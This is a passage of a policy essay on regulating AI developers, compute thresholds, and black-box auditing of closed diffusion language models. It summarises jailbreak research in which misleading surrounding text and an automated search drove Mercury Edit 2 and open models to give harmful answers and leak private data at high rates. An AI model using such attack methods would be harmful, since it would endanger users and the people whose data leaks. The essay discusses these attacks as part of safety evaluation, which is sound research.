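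AB 2013 is stricter than the EU rules in one respect, because it counts an update as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. A startup that turned an autoregressive model into a diffusion model would therefore have to post documentation, however little compute the conversion took. Even a large change to the decoding process might count. In that case, the startup would have to publish information about its data, even if the data hadn't changed, but not about the decoding process.

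### The lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has asked the federal courts to block AB 2013. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the dispute. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

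California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state can require more easily than other kinds of speech. The state also told the appeals court that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing for greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

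A district judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law, so companies have to comply until a court rules otherwise. xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI notes that the appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

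The answer also matters for new architectures, because a state that required companies to publish their training objective or number of denoising steps would face the same objections. xAI's trade secret argument might be stronger against such a law, since a decoding method can be a startup's main invention. California's best reply has been that it requires only a high-level description, and a future law on decoding would be safer if it also required only that.

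### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration.

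The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested each federal attempt at preemption, the use of federal law to displace state law. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is right about the order, which instructs agencies and repeals nothing. But agencies can still ask courts to strike down a state law, and Congress can override one by statute.

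In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

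The startup would likely disclose less, because the federal duty would apply only to large developers and the bar might remove AB 2013, the one state law that covers the startup. Courts would probably have to decide whether a rule about publishing training data "targets development."

No federal standard existed in early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks the new Congress could bring a national standard.

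### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties only to very large models, again with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but its transparency duties apply to models of any size. The startup would have to tell Korean users that they are using generative AI and label the output, but it would not have to explain the model's design.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover small developers. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The accompanying technical requirements include two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and at most 5% of those in the other, so it can't pass by refusing everything. However, much of the content the model must refuse is political, and the company reports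 to the authorities, not to its customers.

| Law | Who has to comply | What the startup would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nothing |
| Illinois law (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Very probably nothing |
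| AB 2013, California | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies generative AI for the public | Publish a summary of its training data |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | Providers of generative AI, for the transparency duties | Notify users and label output |
| Generative AI rules, China | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm |

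### Why lawmakers use training compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and that a developer can estimate it before training begins. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding what a company must do.

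Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and quick to change, and expects fixed thresholds to miss dangerous models. If lawmakers use thresholds anyway, she would prefer that they update them as the field changes and include other measures of risk.

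A training-compute threshold makes sense only if danger rises with capability, capability rises with training compute, and this relationship holds across designs.

### Does danger track capability?

The premise is plausible for the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. A model that cannot plan a serious cyberattack adds little to the risk of one, even if it never refuses a request.

The case for compute thresholds is much weaker for everyday harms. LLaDA and Dream are similar in size, and both were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, yet they differed widely in how often they gave harmful answers, probably because of their safety training. A business that offers a chatbot to teenagers needs to know about such differences, but a compute threshold doesn't measure them.

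Narrow models are another exception. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The order evidently treated specialised models as potentially dangerous with a thousandth of the compute.

### Does capability track training compute?

Within one family of models, it does so fairly well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the prediction error of several hundred autoregressive Transformers:

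L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, at rates set by α and β. More compute allows a larger N, a larger D or both, which lowers the error.

Developers can use the same amount of compute more or less effectively. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used a similar amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%. That difference matters to a buyer, but it is a small error for a legal threshold meant to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of hundreds.

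A company can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's abilities with little compute. SB 53 counts the compute used to train a model and later modify it, but does not mention the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. A startup could therefore benefit from a frontier model and remain far below the law's compute threshold.

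### Does the relationship hold across designs?

The constants A, B, α and β come from experiments on one kind of model. A new design needs new experiments, which could show that it scales better or worse.

If a design gets k times as much capability from each operation as the models lawmakers had in mind, it reaches the capability they associated with 10^26 operations after only 10^26/k operations. The startup's model would need a k of about 417 to reach that level.

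Diffusion models, by contrast, have so far tended to need more training compute than autoregressive ones. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that masked diffusion models needed about 16 times as much to reach the same prediction error. With k at 1/16, a diffusion model trained with 10^26 operations would match an autoregressive one trained with about 6 × 10^24. A compute threshold would then be stricter for diffusion models than for autoregressive models of equal ability. Those experiments used fairly small models, and the results may not apply to Mercury 3. Inception could publish the constants behind its statement that scaling laws hold for diffusion, which would let regulators convert its training compute into an autoregressive equivalent.

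Mercury's advertised efficiency is in generating text, which creates a different problem for the threshold. A cheap, fast model can make many attempts at a task. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check for success, as in breaking into a computer system. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude all of this computation because it takes place after training.

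Extra computation at generation time can also improve each answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that a model given extra computation could beat one 14 times larger on mathematics problems that the smaller model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, a larger model was a better use of computation. Looped and diffusion models can make the extra computation adjustable, so one figure for training compute may cover several systems of different ability.

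All developers also need less compute over time to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the training compute required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, closing a 417-fold gap would take 8.7 halvings, or almost six years. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts the time at about four to ten years.

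*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated a faster fall, with the cost of reaching a given benchmark score dropping about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, so the rate can't simply be applied to training. If training compute did fall that fast, a model like the startup's could match today's 10^26-operation models in under two and a half years.

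### What the thresholds still do well

The strongest reply to these objections is that a rough threshold can still be useful. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, while the startup's training run costs about $330,000. A company that can spend $139 million on training can also afford to assess catastrophic risks, whereas the startup may have fewer than ten employees.

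Defenders can add that no small model has yet matched the leading ones on all kinds of tasks. BDH-CQ is small and cheap to run, but it solves puzzles and is not a general assistant. Mercury 2.5, which is probably much larger than the startup's model, scored just below the median in Artificial Analysis' tests. For the dangers that SB 53 addresses, a gap of 417 is therefore still a wide margin.

The margin will shrink, and California has partly planned for this. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify when a company keeps its model closed, as Inception does with Mercury 3, so the public has to trust the company's own judgment of whether it meets the threshold. The department can only recommend changes, so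 a sudden gain in efficiency could make the definitions outdated before the legislature acts.

None of this justifies using 10^26 FLOP to decide who should explain how a model generates text. The threshold exists to spare small companies from burdensome duties. A short description of the decoding process takes little work to write, and AB 2013 shows that lawmakers are willing to impose light duties without a threshold.

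### Triggers based on capability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how to handle a model mainly by using capability thresholds, which are based on what the model can do, and use estimates of risk to help set those thresholds. The EU can also designate a model below its compute threshold, partly on the basis of the model's capabilities.

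A capability trigger is fair to new designs because it covers an efficient model once the model becomes capable enough. But someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies, so even startups with harmless models would have to pay for tests. The result also depends on the settings used in the test. A diffusion model could fall below the threshold with 16 denoising steps per block and above it with 256, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a motive to test with 16. A workable rule would have to require testing at the strongest settings that customers can use.

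### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They prefer rules triggered by a feature of the whole business, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that risks come from a company's conduct as well as from any single model, and that such a trigger would keep working as techniques change and would spare startups.

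SB 53 and the RAISE Act already partly address this problem with their revenue test. Revenue is easy to audit, but it lags behind model development. A company that earned $20 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028, even if it released its most powerful model in early 2027. A test based on research spending would identify such a company sooner.

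Either version of a company-based trigger could still miss unusual architectures, though, because the companies most willing to try an untested design are often small, and the trigger is meant to exempt small companies. It would cover a diffusion model from Google but not the same model from a startup.

### A trigger for novelty

Lawmakers could instead base the duty on whether the design is new. The closest idea in the research discussed so far comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who urged developers to consider, when choosing an architecture, how readable the model's reasoning would be. They did not propose a legal definition.

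A rule that singles out new architectures is difficult to write. A rule for models that are "not Transformers" would cover AI21's Jamba, which writes from left to right like most models, but could miss Mercury. A rule for models not trained to predict the next token would cover Mercury but miss Jamba and every looped model. Whether either rule covered the model by Fu and colleagues, which is trained on next-token prediction and a second objective, would depend on the wording. Companies would exploit the ambiguity. Inception could truthfully advertise Mercury to customers as an "architectural breakthrough" and tell a regulator that its network is a Transformer.

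Novelty is also temporary. After a few more years of sales, nobody will call diffusion models new, but the reasons for testing them differently will remain because they come from how the models work.

Other areas of law define novelty by comparison with something familiar. EU law treats a food as novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. In the US, the maker of a medical device can take a shorter route to market by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions of safety. The US approach suits AI better because it depends on whether the old evidence still applies. Its known weakness is that small changes can add up over a long series of devices, each equivalent to the last, until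 the product is very different from the original.

A law could apply the same idea without using the word "novel" by requiring companies to answer three questions. Does the model produce tokens out of order or several at a time? Can the amount of computation per answer change while the weights stay the same? Does the model do much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read? A company that answered yes to any of these would have to explain the feature and say whether its safety tests covered it. The startup would have to answer yes to the first two. For a standard autoregressive model without adjustable reasoning, all three answers would be no.

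The second question would also cover many conventional models with adjustable reasoning effort, which is reasonable because their test scores depend on that setting too. The third is harder to apply because "much" needs a limit. OpenAI's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's suggests one possible measure, the amount of computation between two written tokens, but a regulator would have to set the limit.

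Any such trigger could discourage designs that turn out to be safer. He and colleagues found that several older attacks worked less well on diffusion models, and it would be perverse to penalise startups for using a design that resists attacks better. The risk is serious if startups need official approval for an unusual design, but small if they only have to explain it.

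## What can outside researchers learn about a closed model by querying it?

A document alone doesn't let outsiders confirm any answers a startup gives to the three questions about its design, or any claim that its safety tests covered every unusual feature. But anyone with a paid account can send requests to the model and count how often it misbehaves.

### What a clean test result proves

Take a tester who draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection, sends each one once, and gets 300 refusals. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

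(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If a tester runs about 300 tests and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

Testers can easily miss rarer failures. If the model fails once in a thousand requests, a tester who sends 300 has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. It takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that received a million requests of this kind a day would give about a thousand harmful answers in that time.

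These figures assume that the tests are independent. Many safety tests repeat a few requests in several wordings, and a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. If 30 requests are tested in ten wordings each, and the results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

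Comparing two decoding settings takes more work. If a diffusion model failed on 2% of requests with 64 denoising steps and 4% with 16, a tester would need about 1,100 requests at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also need a way to set the number of steps.

### When testers search or retry

Attackers often try a request, look at the answer, and build on whatever came closest to working. Mo and colleagues first tested Mercury Edit 2, an Inception model that fills in missing text, with plain requests from two sets, one of 50 and one of 100. It gave no harmful answers. They then let a program revise the text around the blanks in this way for up to 20 rounds, guided by a second model's scores. The rate of harmful answers rose to 94% on the first set and 83% on the second.

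By the formula above, 50 clean results put the failure rate below about 6%. That limit is correct for plain requests, but not for a deliberate search for inputs that a random sample would miss. A search that finds no failures gives no percentage limit, because a better search might find some. Readers can judge such a search only if the testers report how many attempts they made and what access they had.

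Researchers can also learn more by sending the same request repeatedly. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time on average. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every request, while Model B always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Researchers who send each request only once can't tell the models apart. But an attacker who sends each request 100 times will get at least one harmful answer to about 63% of the requests from Model A, and to only 1% from Model B.

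Mo and colleagues used a temperature of zero in their experiments on open models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so setting it to zero makes the results easier to reproduce, but the experiments don't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying at the settings people normally use.

### Detecting a change behind the interface

A safety result goes out of date when the company changes the model, which can happen without notice or by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks.

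Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The tester collects one pile of answers from the service and another from a reference, such as the model's published weights or the same service at an earlier date. Both piles must come from the same prompts and decoding settings. Even two piles from an identical model will differ, because the model picks its words partly at random, so the tester needs to know whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The test measures it as

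D = S_PP + S_QQ − 2 · S_PQ

S_PP is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, S_QQ is the average between two answers from the service, and S_PQ is the average between one answer from each. The researchers' best measure of similarity counts the positions where two answers match.

Suppose the answer is one word. The reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.52, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.56. D is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the service matched the reference, D would be zero on average. To see how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the two sets of answers together, split them at random and recalculate D, repeating the whole process many times.

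In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, for a total of 250 answers per pile. They allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test nearly always detected a swap to a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

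They then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the audited companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says no audited company knew of the results before publication.

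A failed test means that the answers differ. They may be just as accurate and safe, but the difference is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

### More sensitive tests

Later researchers found weaknesses in model equality testing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when smaller models were quantized, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

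A provider can also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The test scores how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, corrects for shifts that affect all answers equally, and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, it detected the substitution of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. Model equality testing and a rival method detected no 10% substitutions once the researchers had allowed for the range of settings that honest providers use. In one set-up, however, *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution of an older version of the same model.

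Both *API-TAIL* and the rival method need a copy of the advertised model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rival method compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy and checks how highly the copy ranks the service's words.

Other methods track a service over time and don't require a copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a single letter and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of the answer. This was enough to detect one step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported probabilities.

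The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues uses only the text a model returns. It relies on prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, an unchanged model alternates between the two words, while even a slightly altered one tends to return only one of them. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one, a switch from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

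### What a diffusion model changes

Researchers developed these methods on autoregressive models, and some transfer to diffusion models better than others. For a model like Mercury, whose weights are private, the first obstacle is that researchers have no public copy to use as a reference.

| Method | What the tester needs | Prospects for a closed diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from the service and from a reference | Can compare the service with its past self or with another host |
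| *API-TAIL* and the rank-based test | Text and a copy of the model with next-token probabilities | Not usable while the weights are private |
| Probability tracking | First-token probabilities from the service | Usable only if the service reports something equivalent |
| Tracking of near-ties | The first word of many answers | May work, since it needs only text |

Model equality testing could show whether Mercury behaves the same on Amazon's service as on Inception's own. If both offered the same version, a tester could collect 250 answers from each and compare them. The test's power to detect a difference would be uncertain, since Gao and colleagues measured it on autoregressive models.

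Tests that use token probabilities are harder to apply to diffusion models than to autoregressive models. An autoregressive model gives a text an exact probability because it always writes the words in the same order. A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, which may give different probabilities.

Suppose a model has two blanks to fill. If it starts with the first, it gives "New" a probability of 50% and then "York" 90%, so "New York" has a probability of 45%. If it starts with the second, it gives "York" 50% and then "New" 60%, which makes 30%. If the order is chosen at random, the true probability of "New York" is the average, 37.5%. This average is easy to calculate for two blanks, but ten blanks can be filled in more than 3.6 million orders.

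Researchers therefore usually calculate a lower bound by averaging the logarithms instead of the probabilities. In the example, the bound is 36.7%, a little below the true 37.5%. In general,

log p(x) = bound + gap

where the gap is never negative and usually too hard to calculate. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, warn that the gap varies between designs, so the model with the higher bound is not necessarily the one that gives the text a higher probability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) is more optimistic and describes the bound as tight and effective in practice. The two views are compatible. A bound with a small, stable gap could be good enough to track one model over time, but not to compare models with different designs.

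Even the bound requires the network's predictions for partly masked copies of a chosen text, which an ordinary text service does not return. This also makes it harder to check a company's claims about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually test whether a model trained on a text by checking the probability the model assigns to it, and that a masked diffusion model does not provide a single probability. The paper instead measures how the model's error changes as the share of masked tokens rises from 5% to 50%, but this requires access to the model's internals.

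Hidden decoding settings also make models harder to compare. Pynadath and colleagues compared three small diffusion models and found that minor changes in temperature could completely reverse their ranking on a common measure of text quality. They recommend testing each model over a range of temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. An outsider can do this for the settings a service exposes, but not for the number of steps if the provider controls it.

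If a provider uses fewer steps when demand is high, answers collected at noon and at midnight could differ even though the weights are the same. Model equality testing might flag this as a change, but the tester could not tell whether the weights or the settings had changed. Collecting answers at several times of day would at least show whether the differences follow a daily pattern.

A test can also be too lenient. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that deliberately does not flag small changes in temperature, because an honest provider may adjust its settings. That makes sense for catching fraud, but changing a diffusion model's settings can affect safety, so a safety researcher would want to know about it.

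Some safety tests need more control than a text service gives. Li and colleagues note that certain attacks require token probabilities or access to the sequence of blanks the model starts from. If a company offers neither, outside researchers can't run those tests, but attackers can't use the same methods through that service either. That protection ends if the company adds a product for filling in text, as Inception did with Mercury Edit 2.

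### What queries and timing reveal about the design

Outsiders can sometimes infer facts that a company has not published. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues inferred architectural properties from response times and the one probability that many services still report for each token. They tested their method on 32 open models of known size. For models with at least three billion parameters, their estimates of the total parameter count were off by 53% on average.

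With an error of that size, the estimate for a model with 30 billion parameters could fall between about 14 and 46 billion. This is too rough to replace a published figure, but it would distinguish such a model from one with a trillion parameters. The method relies on how an ordinary Transformer's response time grows with its depth and the length of the prompt, so researchers would need to recalibrate it for a diffusion model. It is also expensive, requiring more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters.

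Ellis and colleagues also describe another researcher's method for roughly estimating a model's size by asking it obscure factual questions. Larger models can memorise more facts, so they tend to score higher, and the tester needs only the text of the answers. But someone first has to calibrate the scores on models of known size, and few developers of large diffusion models have published their models' sizes.

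Response times can reveal more about a model than its size. Many providers save their work on recent prompts to answer repeats faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared this saved work between customers, so a fast reply could show that somebody else had sent the same prompt. The timing also suggested that an OpenAI model for converting text into lists of numbers was a Transformer in which each position draws only on earlier ones, which was not public. Similar clues might help identify an unusual design, but a diffusion model that generates text in blocks can also reuse its work on finished text, so it might look conventional.

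Safety researchers can use these techniques, but so can competitors. Ellis and colleagues note that most commercial providers now report fewer probabilities, perhaps because earlier researchers had used them to extract details of the models. The restriction protects trade secrets but also removes information that the cheapest monitoring methods depend on.

### Open models as stand-ins

When a closed model gives too little access, researchers can study an open model with a similar design. For diffusion models, they usually choose LLaDA. A result is more likely to transfer to the closed model if both models share the features that produced it, and open diffusion models differ from one another. For example, DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that it has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing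 the answer.

These differences could affect safety findings. Li and colleagues found that once LLaDA fixes a token, that token influences everything that follows. The effect may be weaker in DiffusionGemma, which keeps replacing uncertain tokens until a block is stable. For a finding about one model to apply to another, their safety training, number of tokens per step and surrounding filters also need to be similar, and outsiders don't know any of these for Mercury 3.

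Even a closely related model can be a poor stand-in for the one a researcher wants to study. Mo and colleagues added one misleading sentence after the blank reply to a harmful request. LLaDA then gave harmful answers 73% of the time, while LLaDA-MoE, a later mixture-of-experts model from the same family, did so 9% of the time.

The same paper contains the most direct check on a commercial product, because the researchers ran their tests on Mercury Edit 2 as well as four open models (LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream). In the table, "misleading text" means fixed passages before and after the blanks, and "search" means the program that revised them over many rounds.

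| Test | Model | Plain request | Misleading text | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50 requests | Four open models | 0–3% | 60–87% | 98–100% |
| | Mercury Edit 2 | 0% | 70% | 94% |
| Harmful answers, 100 requests | Four open models | 0–3% | 58–88% | 98–100% |
| | Mercury Edit 2 | 0% | 74% | 83% |
| Leaks of private data | Four open models | 31–55% | 91–95% | 97–99% |
| | Mercury Edit 2 | 5% | 72% | 98% |

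Like the open models, Mercury Edit 2 was safe on plain harmful requests but became unsafe when the researchers controlled the surrounding text. Without added text, however, it leaked private data in only about 5% of cases, compared with 31% for the best open model. Its developers may have trained it better, or the service may have a filter that the open models lack.

With only 50 requests, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Mercury Edit 2 is also a specialised tool, so the test does not show how Mercury 3 would respond to a customer in a chat. Researchers can therefore use open models to find attacks to try on a commercial model, but results from open models are a poor basis for the figures in its model card.

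### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that querying alone cannot support a thorough audit. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can find failures but can't prove that none exist. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. In the privacy result for Mercury Edit 2, for example, someone who sees only the final answer can't tell a well-trained model from a badly trained one behind a good filter. The difference matters if the company later removes the filter or an attacker gets around it.

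Casper and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access. White-box access to the weights and internal states lets auditors calculate which changes to an input would do the most damage, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also train the model a little more, which can reveal harmful abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. What the paper calls outside-the-box access gives auditors documents, code, data and the results of the company's own tests, which help them choose useful tests and notice shortcuts in development.

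One of the paper's examples is testing whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. With access to internal states, they could check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. Finding no such representation would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics than finding no signs of it in conversations.

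The paper also warns that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence. A startup would do this if it advertised 300 clean tests by an outside firm without saying that the firm had sent only plain requests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing but doesn't claim it is sufficient for every purpose. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because only tests of the actual system give concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice. Black-box testing also carries fewer risks than giving auditors deeper access, and it works on any kind of model, which is useful for new architectures. Tools for interpreting the internal states of an autoregressive Transformer may need adapting before they work on a diffusion model, but anyone can read that model's answers without such tools.

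Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models using full access to an open model. Open models can therefore make up for some of the access researchers lack to closed ones. Black-box testing was also enough to reveal the serious weakness in Mercury Edit 2.

Casper and colleagues are right that querying can't rule out rare or hidden failures. Even if a model gives 3,000 answers without a failure, its failure rate could still be one in a thousand. But the two sides disagree less than the title of the 2024 paper, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," suggests. Both accept that black-box tests have some use and that some audits need more than those tests.

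Some of the most valuable extra access to diffusion models would not require sharing the weights. If testers could fix the number of steps, see the unfinished drafts and read the token probabilities, they could repeat on a commercial model much of the research done on LLaDA. When auditors do need the internals, the paper describes ways to limit the risk of leaks. Auditors can run their analysis through a restricted interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, has long relied on visits of this kind.

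### Permission to test

Researchers also need permission to test a closed model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent testing, and that companies often welcome research in their documentation without saying which tests would break the rules. The paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, while Midjourney added penalties such as account suspension and legal action to its terms. This uncertainty can deter researchers even if a company never enforces its rules.

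The paper proposes a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety testing. Existing promises mostly protect people who look for security holes. They may not cover someone who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice or treats men and women differently.

A safe harbour would help researchers who study Inception's models, because the company's public terms make no exception for research. Even a harmless comparison of 250 Wikipedia continuations could break its rule against automated collection. This is much less of a problem for the models whose weights AI21, Liquid AI and Google publish, since researchers can run them on their own machines within the limits of the licence.

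Cost is a smaller obstacle. If each request and its answer took 1,000 tokens in total, 3,000 safety tests would use three million tokens, or 3% of the 100 million that Inception gives new users for free. Free research credits would matter more for long automated searches. The size estimates by Ellis and colleagues would take about 2,000 times the free allowance.

Companies can also give selected evaluators or government institutes confidential access. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that some developers of leading models had let outside auditors test their models but, as far as was publicly known, only with black-box access. Those developers were large companies, and it is unclear how many startups do the same. Such agreements are often private, so a startup that advertises no research programme may still give outsiders access. The EU's AI Office can demand access without a company's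 agreement, but its duty of confidentiality limits what it can share.

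## What does disclosure cost a startup, and will the market reward it?

A startup that publishes its decoding settings or opens its model to researchers must spend staff time on it and may lose some of its lead over rivals. Large companies can handle both more easily. Badly designed disclosure rules could therefore protect market leaders from smaller companies with better designs.

### Giving away the method

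Published research explains how diffusion models work in general, but Inception's rivals lack its loss weighting, sampler and serving engine. These may be Inception's only advantages that Google, which has far more chips and its own diffusion model, could not quickly match. A rival could train a model to imitate Mercury's answers, but it couldn't learn from them how to produce answers quickly, and Inception sells speed. A company also can't take back a secret once it has published it.

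The usual reply is that describing a method reveals much less than releasing the code. Inception published Mercury's general loss function in June 2025 and still raised $50 million later that year. Some settings are also hard to hide. Inception lets customers stream the intermediate denoising steps, so if the stream includes every step, a rival with a paid account can count them. The EU rules allow the company to share unpublished details with regulators in confidence.

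But even a short description can help a rival. If a startup tried 50 remasking rules before finding one that worked, a sentence naming that rule would save a rival from testing the other 49. Confidential reporting avoids this problem, but customers and researchers learn nothing from it. Startups have good reason to withhold the exact rule or the weighting function. They have less reason to withhold that a model fills in several tokens at once or uses fewer steps when demand is high, since any competent rival would already suspect as much.

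### What the paperwork costs

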